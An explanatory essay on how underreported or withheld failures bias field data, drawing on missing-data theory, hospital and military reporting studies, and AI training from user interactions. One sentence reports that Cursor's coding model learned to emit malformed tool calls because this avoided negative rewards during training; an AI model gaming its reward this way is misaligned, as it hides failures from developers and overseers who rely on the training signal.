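# Learning from field data when operators withhold failures

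## Field data, reports and what it means for a failure to be missing

Field data are records of people using a system for real work, rather than in tests or laboratory studies. Manufacturers and regulators use them to estimate how often a product fails, and AI developers also train on them. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for improving a language model directly from its conversations with users, without separate ratings. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its model on users' sessions and produces a new version every five hours.

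Much of this material passes through an operator, the person or organisation that uses the system and can influence the records kept about it. Operators overlook some failures, find others too trivial to write down, and would rather keep others secret. The remaining records are therefore a skewed sample of what happened, and how far an analyst can trust them depends on why the others are missing.

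A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows the problem on a small scale. A driverless Cruise car ran over a pedestrian whom a human-driven car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, but its detection system did not register the woman underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, employees described the crash to the regulator in a video call the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video, but a technical fault kept the relevant part from running. The written report that afternoon was required to include post-crash details, but it also omitted the dragging. Cruise handed over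 the full video the same day but did not correct the report, and a further report ten days after the crash still omitted the dragging. The company later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine.

A database built from such reports would include this crash but not the fact that the car drove off with a person beneath it, which matters most to anyone trying to improve the car. Investigators obtained a video in this case, but for AI incidents in general, companies still decide how, when and what to report, as Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026).

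### From an event to a training record

CDC's *About FoodNet*, a page from the US public health agency, describes a "burden of illness pyramid" that shows how cases of food poisoning get lost. Some of the people exposed to a germ fall ill, some of the ill see a doctor, and some of those give a specimen. Laboratories test some of the specimens for the right organism, find it in some of those, and report these cases to a health department. The CDC points out in an earlier version of the pyramid that an illness goes unreported if any step fails.

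An AI system's failure enters a training set as a failure only if someone notices it, judges it to be a failure and decides to report it, and the developer keeps the record and labels it correctly. The reporting rate is the probability that all of these steps happen. It equals the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier ones happened. For example, if there are four steps and each lets through 56% of the cases that reach it, about 10% of failures end up in the data as failures.

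Detecting failures depends heavily on people. Hospital informatics staff in Australia, interviewed for *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time*, said they have trouble detecting software errors unless clinicians bring cases to them. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, describes how a diagnostic AI that fails to raise an alarm leaves no output to log, and the missed diagnosis is recorded as the clinician's omission. Chatbot users can miss failures too. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude, found transcripts in which users had adopted false beliefs from the model, apparently without realising it.

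Even an attentive operator cannot detect some failures from a single case. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a device that assigns an 80% probability of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 have it. No single patient's result is evidence of a malfunction, since a patient with an 80% chance of disease has a 20% chance of not having it. The error shows only in the 100 results taken together.

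Someone must then judge that what happened was a failure. *What do family physicians consider an error?*, a survey of physicians, suggests that doctors weigh whether they know of any harm, whether the event is common or rare, and whether an individual or the system is responsible. They may not count a harmless, common slip that no individual caused. Babic and colleagues also imagine a triage tool that physicians ignore because it is not much use. Nothing has malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, so nobody files a report, and the manufacturer never learns that its product does not help.

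Then someone has to decide to report. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, lists barriers found in earlier research, including fear of exposing incompetence, fear of reprisal, lack of time, and the belief that reporting changes nothing. *Development of a multicomponent intervention to improve medication error reporting* treats completing and submitting the form as a separate behaviour from deciding to report, and one that has to fit into a working day. Many incidents can go unreported at this point. In *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, Schwappach, Hautz and colleagues (2026) surveyed Swiss physicians about safety incidents involving medical-record software and found that about half of the incidents had not been formally reported.

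Developers can also mislabel the failures that are reported to them. Babic and colleagues describe a case in the US regulator's device database in which a heart analysis missed a patient's disease. The manufacturer filed it as an injury associated with the device, then traced the error to a human analyst. Training or evaluating on that label would attribute the analyst's mistake to the software. Scoring can also miss failures that are the software's own. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's account of its training, the coding model learned to emit broken tool calls (malformed requests to other software) because doing so avoided negative rewards. Those failures went unpenalised because of how the training process turned sessions into scores, not because users hid them.

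At all these steps, failures go missing for three main reasons: nobody noticed, somebody noticed but did not think the event worth reporting, or somebody deliberately withheld it. These reasons can overlap, since a busy nurse who also fears blame has two reasons to leave a form blank, but they need different remedies. Protecting people from punishment does not help them report a failure they never saw, and a better sensor helps little if the operator deletes its output.

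### A running example

The table below shows an invented example, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. People use a system 10,000 times. Most uses are routine and some are hard, and the system fails far more often on the hard ones. Operators record every success and half of the failures on routine uses, but only one in ten of the failures on hard uses, perhaps because those are more embarrassing or more difficult to recognise.

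| | Routine uses | Hard uses | All uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Failures | 160 | 400 | 560 |
| True failure rate | 2% | 20% | 5.6% |
| Reporting rate for failures | 50% | 10% | 21% |
| Failures in the records | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Successes in the records | 7,840 | 1,600 | 9,440 |
| Failure rate in the records | 1.0% | 2.4% | 1.3% |

A developer who computes the failure rate from these records gets 1.3%, less than a quarter of the true rate. Hard uses are ten times as risky as routine ones, but in the records they look only about 2.4 times as risky. Hard uses also produce 71% of all failures but only a third of the recorded ones, so a developer who sets priorities by counting reports would wrongly put routine uses first.

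### Why data are missing

In *Inference and Missing Data*, Rubin (1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that makes data missing. Later work, notably the textbook by Roderick Little and Donald Rubin, made the resulting categories the standard vocabulary for such gaps. To define them, let X be what the data record about a case (here, whether the use was routine or hard), let Y be its outcome, and let R equal 1 if the outcome is in the data and 0 if it is not.

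Data are missing completely at random when the chance of being recorded is the same for every case:

P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1).

A disk fault that wipes a random third of the logs is an example of this. The developer's estimate becomes less precise, but the failure rate among the surviving records is still 5.6%, apart from random variation.

Data are missing at random when the chance of being recorded depends only on things that are themselves recorded:

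P(R = 1 | X, Y) = P(R = 1 | X).

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates data missing at random with a weighing scale that gives more blank readings on a soft surface than on a hard one. If someone recorded the surface, and blanks occur at random within each type of surface, the weights are missing at random. The name misleads many readers because the blanks are random only after allowing for what is recorded.

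All other missing data are missing not at random, which means that the chance of a value being missing depends on the value itself, even among cases whose recorded data are identical. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) adapts an example from Little and Rubin in which a school collects its pupils' age, gender and weight status. If some pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, the data are missing completely at random. If older teenagers refuse to give their weight, the data are missing at random, because the school knows everyone's age. If obese pupils don't report their weight because they are embarrassed, the data are missing not at random.

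The embarrassed pupils are also a case of self-censoring, in which a value directly causes its own absence. *Causal Inference With Outcome-Dependent Missingness And Self-Censoring* (2023) calls it a particularly difficult obstacle to valid inference, and *Response to Discussions of "Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models"* (2025) names income surveys and sensitive health questions as common settings for it. Data can also be missing not at random without self-censoring. If an overloaded network both makes a system fail and interrupts its logging, and nobody records the load, failures will be missing more often than successes, even though no failure caused its own absence and no one hid anything.

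The running example is self-censoring, and without that the developer could recover the true failure rate. Suppose operators instead kept half of all routine records and a tenth of all hard ones, and chose which to keep before they knew the outcome. On average, the developer would receive 4,000 routine records with 80 failures and 200 hard records with 40 failures. The total of 120 failures is the same as in the table, and the overall rate, 120 out of 4,200 or 2.9%, is still wrong. But the rates within each kind of use are now correct, at 2% and 20%, so a developer who knows that four fifths of all uses are routine can calculate the true overall rate, 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%. This calculation fails in the original example because the rates within each kind of use are wrong.

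Standard statistical software mostly relies on the assumption that data are missing at random, and Mohan and Pearl criticize a tendency to make this assumption blindly. They quote Rubin's 1976 advice that "the practising statistician should explicitly consider the process that causes missing data". With field data, that means asking who saw the failure and what they stood to lose by reporting it.

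### Withheld records, missing labels and the total number of uses

In the school example, every pupil is on the register and only the weight is missing. Field data often have a worse gap because some records are withheld. A withheld record is a case that does not appear in the data, so its difficulty, date and operator are missing along with its outcome. A case with a missing label is in the data, but its outcome is unknown or it is wrongly counted as a success.

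Clinical machine learning has many missing labels. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) describes models that use hospital records to predict whether a patient will die within a year. If a patient never comes back, the hospital may not know whether that patient is alive. The paper also describes models that advise doctors against laboratory tests with predictable results. When a doctor follows the advice, the test isn't done, so no one finds out whether the prediction was right. Statisticians call these selective labels, because an outcome is known only where someone made a particular decision.

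The 440 missing failures in the running example could take any of these forms. If operators delete them, the developer has 9,560 records and a failure rate of 1.3%. If operators keep the records but leave the outcome blank, the developer can see 80 blanks among the routine uses and 360 among the hard ones, which is a strong hint about where to look. If the logging software marks every case as a success unless someone objects, the developer has 10,000 complete-looking records and a failure rate of 1.2%. Failures that nobody noticed naturally end up in this last form, and nothing in the file marks them as suspect. The Cruise crash comes close to this form, because the case was on file but its worst feature was left out.

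A developer can detect withheld records if they know the total number of uses from another source, such as billing data or a counter in the device. A developer who knows that there were 10,000 uses can see that 440 records are missing. If it is also safe to assume that every success was recorded, all 440 must be failures and the true failure rate is 5.6%, though the records cannot confirm that assumption. Without the total, the developer cannot tell from the same file that anything is missing. Many reporting systems have no such total. The US database of medical device reports does not include how often each device is used, and Babic and colleagues conclude that it cannot be used to compare the safety of products.

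### Missing failures and surplus complaints

Selection does not always flatter the system. If failures enter the data at one rate and successes at another, then

odds of failure in the records = true odds of failure × (reporting rate for failures ÷ reporting rate for successes).

In the running example the ratio of reporting rates is 0.21, so the system looks safer than it is. A complaint button can raise the ratio far above one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that users of the same system send feedback after 30% of failures and 1% of successes. The developer receives roughly 168 messages about failures and 94 about successes, so a system that fails 5.6% of the time appears to fail 64% of the time.

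Film viewers mostly watch and rate films they expect to like, so poor ratings are scarce, as Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) explain in *Recommendations as Treatments*. *Positivity Bias in Customer Satisfaction Ratings* (2018) used a model trained on rated customer service chats to predict the ratings of customers who gave none. Most of those customers had probably been dissatisfied, according to the model's predictions from the chat logs, though nobody asked them. Votes on an AI tool that reviews scientific papers also leaned positive, with 407 up and 283 down, but *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that users voted on only 2.5% of the comments they saw, so the opinions of those who didn't vote are unknown.

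Written comments can instead overrepresent problems. In two surveys of software users, *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) found that many people who gave high ratings still left a negative comment, probably hoping someone would fix the problem. *Bias-Aware Design for Informed Decisions* (2022) reports that people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to post on review sites than people with middling ones. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) cites evidence that this tendency is strongest for bad experiences, especially among new reviewers. A complaint channel may therefore exaggerate the overall failure rate and still miss most of the minor failures.

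Organisations, like individuals, differ in how readily they report failures. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, account for the great majority of the 943 reports on AI medical devices that Babic and colleagues examined. These products may be worse than their competitors or more widely used, or their manufacturers may be unusually diligent about reporting.

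## Which failures go unreported in medicine

Researchers can't calculate a reporting rate from reports alone, because they also need a count of the failures that nobody reported. In medicine, they can get that count from patients' charts, which hospital staff keep for every patient whether or not anyone files an incident report. Researchers can search a sample of charts for harm and then check whether each harmful event is in the reporting system.

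HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, used this design on patients of Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers people over 65. The inspectors took a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008. They selected 420 cases in which the billing data listed a condition that the patient had not arrived with, a nurse reading the chart saw signs of harm, or the patient was back in hospital within 30 days. Physicians read the charts of these cases and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The inspectors then wrote to the hospitals, described each event and asked whether any incident reporting system contained it. The hospitals answered for 293 events and had reports of 40, which means staff had not reported the other 86%.

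Harm in this sense is broader than error because it includes side effects and complications that good care could not have prevented. According to *Adverse Events*, HHS OIG's overview of its inspectors' work, better care could have prevented 43% of the harm events in a later sample of patients, from October 2018.

### From 86% missed to 49%

The inspectors repeated the comparison with that later sample. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in July 2025, traces 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients. Hospitals answered questions about 266 of these events, and the inspectors estimated that 49% had never entered the hospitals' systems.

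Part of the apparent improvement from 86% to 49% may come from a change in what was counted. The 2012 report covered incident reporting systems, while the 2025 report also included other kinds of surveillance. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, hospitals found 54% of the captured events through reviews of medical records and 40% through real-time monitoring of patients. A hospital that reviews its medical records will find more harm even if its staff report no more than before.

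The share of events that hospitals missed could be as high as 65%, not 49%. Fierce Healthcare reports that the inspectors could not establish whether hospitals had captured another 16% of events. Hospitals confirmed capturing only 94 of the 266 events, or 35%. They were answering in 2023 about patients from 2018, and some may have lost track of reports that once existed.

Hospitals report even fewer events to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memo, tracks the 94 captured events. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them externally, but hospitals reported only five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. An outside database built from these hospitals' reports would therefore contain about 12 of the 266 events, or 4.5%, not counting any reports to patient safety organisations,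 which the law keeps confidential.

Of the ten events that hospitals should have reported but did not, two caused permanent harm and two contributed to a patient's death. In one of the fatal cases, a patient with dying intestinal tissue waited five days for surgery. Staff at that hospital could not say whether they had reported the event, and HHS OIG counted such events as unreported.

### Dutch comparisons and drug reactions

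Patients and their families might report what staff leave out. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, tested this at 14 Dutch hospitals, where reviewers had found 498 adverse events in 5,375 charts from 2004. The researchers looked for these events in staff incident reports, informal complaints, formal complaints and legal claims, matching first by patient and then by description of the event. Of the patients harmed by their care, 62 appeared in these files, but mostly in connection with something else. The researchers found only 18 of the 498 events, or 3.6%. Staff had reported ten and patients or relatives nine, with one event reported by both. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since the researchers could not match anonymous reports and did not see complaints that arrived after 2004.

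In *Registration of catheter-related complications in adverse events reporting systems* (2021), Laan, Godfried and Geerlings checked how many of 803 catheter complications appeared in the reporting systems. Dutch law requires doctors to file adverse events, and the researchers expected to find about a quarter of the complications. They found 13, or 1.6%. Many of the complications were fairly minor, such as inflamed veins, but the systems contained only 5 of the 46 bloodstream and urinary infections.

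| Study | Harmful events found in charts | Events also in the hospitals' systems | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHS OIG, 2012 | 293 | 40 | 14% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | 266 | 94 | 35%, with 16% unclear |
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | 498 | 18 | 3.6% |
| Laan and colleagues | 803 | 13 | 1.6% |

Hazell and Shakir's 2006 review estimated that about 94% of drug reactions go unreported, the median across the studies it covered.

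Chart review is an imperfect way to measure adverse events. As Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues point out, the number that reviewers find depends heavily on how far they must agree and how confident they must be. The people who write charts are also often the people who would file the incident report, so reviewers won't find an error that a clinician has hidden thoroughly. Chart review is therefore much better at revealing harm that staff recorded but did not report than harm that someone deliberately covered up.

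### Severity, type of event and profession

Severe harm is hardly more likely to be reported than mild harm. In the 2012 study, staff had reported 2 of the 18 events (11%) that ended in permanent disability or death, compared with 14% of all events. The other 16 included four fatal bleeds caused by blood-thinning drugs. The 2025 study also found that hospitals captured severe events no more often than temporary ones. In the Dutch comparison, the reported events were somewhat more severe on average, but with only 18 of them the researchers had about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of that size. Reporting to outside bodies can be just as incomplete for severe events. *Patient safety in primary care* cites an analysis of 113 Swedish malpractice claims over deaths and serious injuries, of which medical officers had reported only 20% to the national health board.

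The type of event matters far more. In the 2012 study, staff had reported every patient fall but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events. A fall happens at one moment, a nurse sees it or soon discovers it, and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas an infection or a blood clot develops over days. Some hospital administrators told HHS OIG they worried that this difference steers safety work towards falls and away from harm that is harder to see.

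Diagnostic errors are especially scarce in incident reports. de Feijter, de Grave and colleagues (2012), in *A Comprehensive Overview of Medical Error in Hospitals*, sorted the incidents from three sources at one Dutch hospital into the same categories. Problems with diagnosis or assessment made up 0.8% of the items in staff incident reports, 9.7% of those in patient complaints and 16% of those in a review of the charts of patients who had died. The last figure rests on only 51 items, and patients who die are not typical, but the share in complaints was also much higher than in staff reports. The researchers suggest that doctors may see no point in reporting a wrong diagnosis they already know about, or may not learn that it was wrong until much later.

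The pattern depends partly on who reports. Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in the 2012 study. Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues also found that nurses and student nurses were the largest group of reporters, and they suggest that incident reports therefore mostly concern nursing care, while adverse events often arise from doctors' work. Many doctors do not think of a surgical complication as an incident to report. They discuss it at a morbidity and mortality meeting, where colleagues review deaths and complications, and some of the Dutch hospitals kept only handwritten notes of these meetings. Doctors may learn from the complications they discuss there, but people who rely on the incident database don't see them.

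These habits can change. Laan and colleagues cite earlier research on Dutch surgery, where recording complications is part of the daily routine and the records contain 85% of serious adverse events. Convenience may also help. In their own data, hospitals whose reporting system was built into the electronic patient record had registered 12 of 422 catheter complications, compared with 1 of 381 at the other hospitals. But even the higher rate is under 3%, so an easily accessible form did little where doctors had no routine of filling it in.

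### Does a high count mean a dangerous hospital?

If one hospital files twice as many incident reports as another, a regulator may conclude that it is more dangerous or that its staff report a larger share of incidents. England has enough data to test both explanations. Its National Reporting and Learning System collects incident reports from across the National Health Service, and regulators have used the counts to judge hospital safety. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) compared each hospital trust's reports per 100 admissions in 2011 with other measures of its quality.

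Researchers had expected safer hospitals to report more. But the correlation between a trust's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for how ill its patients were, was −0.01, practically zero. Reporting rates also did not vary significantly with patients' ratings of their care or with the number of beds, doctors or nurses. A regulator therefore cannot read a high count as either a good or a bad sign. The counts may still contain information about safety, because the death rate is a poor guide to how many deaths a hospital could have avoided.

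Changes in report counts over time are just as hard to interpret. Acute hospitals in England filed about 67,000 reports between 2003 and 2005, when the reporting system was new, and nearly 1.1 million in a single year by 2013, but nobody would infer that danger had grown to match. In the running example, if operators began to record every failure, the number of recorded failures would jump from 120 to 560 even though the system had not changed.

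Lawsuits may also affect what staff write down. Trusts with more legal claims per bed had more reports of harm, and Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may document an incident when they expect a claim. But the paper's summary describes a negative link between claims and reports overall, while its tables show no significant link.

### Concealment, definition and habit

Hospitals mostly explained the missing events by saying that staff had not considered them reportable. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* lists the reasons given in the 2025 study. Staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, usually because they were known complications or side effects, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. Recording the event was not standard practice for 16% (Fierce Healthcare gives 18%), and 4% were discovered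 after the patient had gone home. Hospitals said that only 8% were events their systems should have captured. Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* notes that several hospitals required staff to disclose only events that led to serious injury or death.

The 2012 answers were similar, though hospitals admitted to more lapses. Administrators thought staff had not recognised about seven in ten of the unreported events as reportable, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was an expected side effect. The rest were of a kind that staff usually report, and administrators suspected that staff had been short of time or had assumed a colleague would report them.

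Hospitals attributed roughly 70% to 85% of the unreported events to definitions, habits and difficulty in recognising harm. These figures do not measure concealment, because they rely on what hospital officials told a federal inspector years after the event, and few officials would volunteer that a colleague had hidden something. Some concealment may also be counted under the innocent explanations, since a mistake can be described as a "known complication".

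One case in the 2025 memo shows how hard it is to separate the two. A hospital did not report a gut infection to the federal tracking system because, its staff said, the patient had arrived with it. The inspectors' physicians found that the infection had developed more than three days after admission. The hospital could have honestly misread the rules, but leaving the infection out also spared it a report against itself. HHS OIG notes that its earlier work raised similar concerns about hospitals departing from the federal definitions of infections.

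Unclear definitions cannot explain much of the underreporting of falls, because an elderly person who falls and needs hospital treatment for a major injury has plainly been harmed. HHS OIG found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of such falls among their Medicare residents, and that home health agencies failed to report more than half. Hospital staff in the 2012 study, by contrast, had entered every fall in their internal systems. The settings differ, though, and careless paperwork may account for some of the missing reports.

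There is also some direct evidence that fear discourages reporting. Howell and colleagues found fewer reports at trusts whose staff said management punishes people involved in incidents, and more at trusts that encouraged reporting, kept reports confidential and told staff what had changed as a result. The correlations were weak, at −0.18 for punishment and 0.26 for encouragement, so fear of punishment explains only a small part of the differences between trusts. The Betsy Lehman Center, a patient safety agency in Massachusetts, also attributes some under-reporting to fear among staff.

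In the Dutch comparison, the events that staff reported were more preventable on average than the events that nobody reported. Reviewers rated preventability on a six-point scale, and the ten reported events averaged 4.6, against 3.0 for the unreported ones. If staff mainly hid their own mistakes, we would expect the opposite. Ten events are far too few to settle the matter, and the reporters may have been describing other people's mistakes. But the result fits what administrators told HHS OIG, that staff tend to think incident reports are for errors and so leave out harm that involved no error.

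### What a model would learn from hospital reports

Suppose a developer trains a model to warn of harm to patients, using incident reports and complaints because they are easy to obtain. The developer labels every patient with a report as harmed and every other patient as unharmed. In the sample studied by Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues, 348 patients had a report of any kind, and 62 of them had suffered an adverse event, so the label "harmed" would be right 18% of the time. Of the 441 patients who had suffered an adverse event, 379 had no report, so 86% of the harmed patients would be labeled "unharmed".

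The labels carry some information about harm. About 7.5% of the patients without a report had suffered an adverse event, and patients with a report were more than twice as likely to have suffered one. This may be because sicker patients stay longer and have more adverse events and more reports of every kind. But most of the reports described a problem other than the adverse event, so a model trained on their text would learn about that problem instead of the harm.

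Uneven reporting would also skew the model toward the types of failure that operators report most often. In the running example, operators are five times as likely to record a failure on a routine use as on a hard one. In the 2012 hospital sample, staff were 17 times as likely to report a fall as a catheter event. A model trained on those reports would predict falls well but assign almost no risk to catheters. The developer could correct for this with a count of all events of each type, but could not get that count from the reports.

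Failures can go unreported without anyone hiding them. A hospital that regards infections as a normal part of care, and so never records them, leaves the same gap in the data as one that conceals them. A clearer definition of failure would lead only the first hospital to report its infections.

Developers of AI medical devices have less evidence about which failures go unreported, because reports of device failures come without a set of patient charts to check them against. This includes the 943 reports on AI devices that Babic and colleagues examined in MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of device reports. HHS OIG notes that other federal reporting rules, including those for medical devices, did not apply to any of the harm events in its 2018 sample, so that sample does not fill the gap. Many AI devices help with diagnosis, and diagnostic errors made up less than 1% of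 the items in the Dutch incident reports. If staff mistake the result of a wrong diagnosis for the natural course of the disease, they have no reason to suspect the software.

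## Which failures go unreported in the military

*Lying to Ourselves* (Wong and Gerras, 2015) describes US Army officers who knew what they had to report and submitted false information, whereas hospital staff mostly left out harm that they did not think they had to report. Wong and Gerras, both retired officers at the US Army War College, held discussions with scores of officers, from captains to former brigade commanders.

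A War College study in 2002 found that the Army required company commanders to fit 297 days of mandatory training into 256 available days. In 2012 the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations and found none where companies could finish all the mandatory training and paperwork while preparing to deploy. Yet units could rarely admit to falling short. A commander who reported full compliance in 2002 would have claimed at least 41 days of training that never took place, or 14% of the total, unless some sessions counted towards two requirements.

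Most officers at first denied ever filing a false report. About 20 minutes into the discussion, they usually started talking about "fudging" or "checking the box". One captain recalled that the smartest soldier in a squad of nine would take an online course nine times so that everyone had a certificate. Another reported for months that 90% of the unit's vehicles were ready, while expecting them all to break down if anyone ordered a move.

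### Reports that cost time or careers

In Iraq and Afghanistan, units had to prepare a "storyboard", a PowerPoint account with pictures, after every contact with the enemy. A senior officer told Wong and Gerras that people left contacts unreported because they thought the storyboards were useless and didn't want the hassle. A captain with four hours between missions did file them, but after a couple of months he began to paste in old storyboards from similar incidents. The unreported contacts make attacks look rarer than they were. The captain's reused storyboards keep the count right but describe the wrong events, which would mislead anyone studying how attacks happen.

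Officers were more careful with reports that brought help. One said that reports of troops under fire or casualties needing evacuation were prompt and accurate because everybody knew what they were for. The captain who pasted storyboards had already reported each incident by voice and written a debrief. The same event can be well documented in one set of records and missing or false in another. An analyst should prefer the records that operators themselves depend on.

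Some officers falsified reports to avoid the consequences of an honest one. After a bomb injured a platoon leader and the officer about to take over, a captain had to report how close they had been to the blast, as part of a check for brain injury. The captain changed one of the distances so that nobody would order an evacuation and leave the platoon without a leader. A researcher using such reports to study how close a blast must be to injure the brain would have the wrong distance in the cases where someone feared an injury.

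Officers also disagreed about which failures they could leave out. Some thought it acceptable to keep quiet when a soldier fired a weapon by accident, while others, especially in combat units, considered accidental firing a serious breach that they had to report. So the reporting rate for the same kind of event depends on who is in command.

Career concerns also discourage honest reporting. A commander who truthfully reports that 85% of soldiers have completed a course stands out if every other commander reports 100%, and officers felt this pressure more keenly because the Army was shrinking. A colonel described how ratings of the local forces that American units worked with dropped to red when a new American unit arrived and rose to green as it prepared to leave. Similar pressure may explain this pattern. Anyone who compared each commander's first and last ratings would see a series of successful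 tours, even if the local force had never changed.

Wong and Gerras talked to officers at a handful of bases and did not check any records against events, so their study cannot show what share of enemy contacts units left unreported. They also cite a 1970 War College study in which officers from first lieutenant to brigadier general described inaccurate reporting as widespread, which suggests that the problem is old.

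### Accidents and fires

Accidents often also appear in medical or repair records, so auditors can check accident reports against those records, much as researchers did with hospital charts. The US Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Accident Reporting* (2010) describes one such comparison across the department. A working group sampled the nearly 1.9 million injuries in the military's medical databases for 2004 and found a large disparity between the accidental injuries recorded there and the accidents in the services' safety centre files.

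The Naval Safety Command compared two counts of fires. A briefing from the Navy's regional maintenance centres in August 2022 listed 508 fires, while the safety reporting system contained 203, or 40% of that number. The true share may be lower, because the maintenance centres do not report fires consistently either. Some of the gap may be unintentional, since ships had poor connections to the reporting system.

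People who report a lot may also leave out a lot. *Safety underreporting during naval operations* found that, aboard ship, each additional safety event a person had reported was associated with a 65% higher likelihood that they had also failed to report safety issues. People in dangerous jobs see more incidents, so they have more to report and more to leave out. A ship that files many reports may therefore still have many unreported problems.

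Even recorded accidents can be hard to learn from. *Military Aviation Mishaps* (2018), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, examined 35 items of information that the services had agreed to provide on aviation accidents. The safety centres did not collect standardised data for 10 to 17 of these items, depending on the service.

Even when a failure is reported, other units that need to know about it may never see the report. The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all fly the Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and tilts its rotors to fly like an aeroplane. Four fatal Osprey accidents since 2022 have killed 20 service members. The services did not routinely share hazard and accident reports with each other's Osprey units, according to GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025). The Department of Defense agreed to GAO's recommendation to fix this, but GAO still listed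 it as open in July 2026.

### The Osprey's readiness records

A quarter of a century earlier, Marines had falsified records about the same aircraft, the Osprey. In late 2000 the Marine Corps was waiting for approval to start full-rate production, after two crashes that year had killed 23 Marines. In January 2001 the Navy Secretary's office received an anonymous letter and a secret recording from the training squadron, the only one then flying the Marine version. CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey* (2001) quotes the squadron's commander telling Marines on the tape that they needed to "lie or manipulate the data" because the programme was in jeopardy.

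The DoD Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2001) summarises the investigation that followed. Investigators held more than 700 interviews and examined about 3,000 maintenance documents. They confirmed that the squadron had created false maintenance and readiness records between 20 December 2000 and 11 January 2001. The commander had felt pressure from superiors to raise the readiness figures and so improve the chances of a favourable production decision. Other officers condoned the falsification. The commander and his immediate superior received letters of reprimand.

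CBS News reports that investigators found no evidence that a senior officer directed or suggested the fraud. At the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2001), held before the investigation finished, the head of Marine aviation denied that the commander had been under pressure to show better figures. But a commander who knows that an aircraft's future depends on a number can feel pressure without an order.

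The general said the alleged falsification made readiness look like, for example, 80% when it was really 60%. That would make the share of aircraft unfit to fly appear to be 20%, half the true 40%. The false records did not cause either crash, because they began after the second one. By then the Marine Corps had grounded the Ospreys, so nobody would discover in flight that an aircraft reported as ready was not. The captain's 90% vehicle figure could similarly go unchallenged until someone tried to drive the vehicles.

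The three weeks of false records came just before a major decision, though they would hardly affect an average over several years. At a May 2001 hearing, published as the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Report of the Panel to Review the V-22 Program* (2002), Senator Carl Levin asked how the Osprey had come within a couple of weeks of approval for full-rate production despite serious safety problems. An independent panel had just concluded that the aircraft was not ready for full-rate production or operational use.

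Marine squadrons other than the Osprey's also overstated their readiness. The DoD Inspector General notes that Navy auditors found overstated readiness in 9 of the 15 Marine aviation squadrons they checked in 2001, though this does not show that these other squadrons falsified anything on purpose.

### Counting the Patriot's hits

False successes can also enter the records without anyone lying. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army fired Patriot missiles at Scud missiles Iraq had launched at Israel and Saudi Arabia. Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* recalls that General Norman Schwarzkopf put the Patriot's record at 33 out of 33, and President Bush at 41 out of 42. The House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992) traces how the official success rate fell from 100% to 96%, 80%, 70% and finally 52%. The Army had high confidence in only 25%.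 The committee blamed the confusion of war, misleading signals from the Patriot's computer and the lack of systematic searches for damage in Saudi Arabia, and found no fault with the crews.

The first false successes came from the Patriot's computer. A Patriot missile explodes near its target instead of hitting it, and the computer recorded a "probable kill" if the explosion was near the target's calculated position. The computer counted explosions at up to six times the distance needed for a good chance of destroying the warhead. Scuds also tended to break up in flight, and crews launched at least 45% of their Patriots at debris or false targets.

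The Army then compiled these reports carelessly. Davis (1992), testifying to Congress for its auditors in *Operation Desert Storm*, examined the two main documents behind the 70% figure. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had filled in from telephone calls. Several times, operators had reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles launched, and some entries had no supporting records.

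The other document was a draft report on ground damage. It counted a warhead as destroyed in the air unless someone had found damage from it, but some units never looked for damage. A single engineer gathered the evidence over 24 days in Saudi Arabia and always reached the sites days or weeks after the impact, often after people had filled in the craters and removed the debris.

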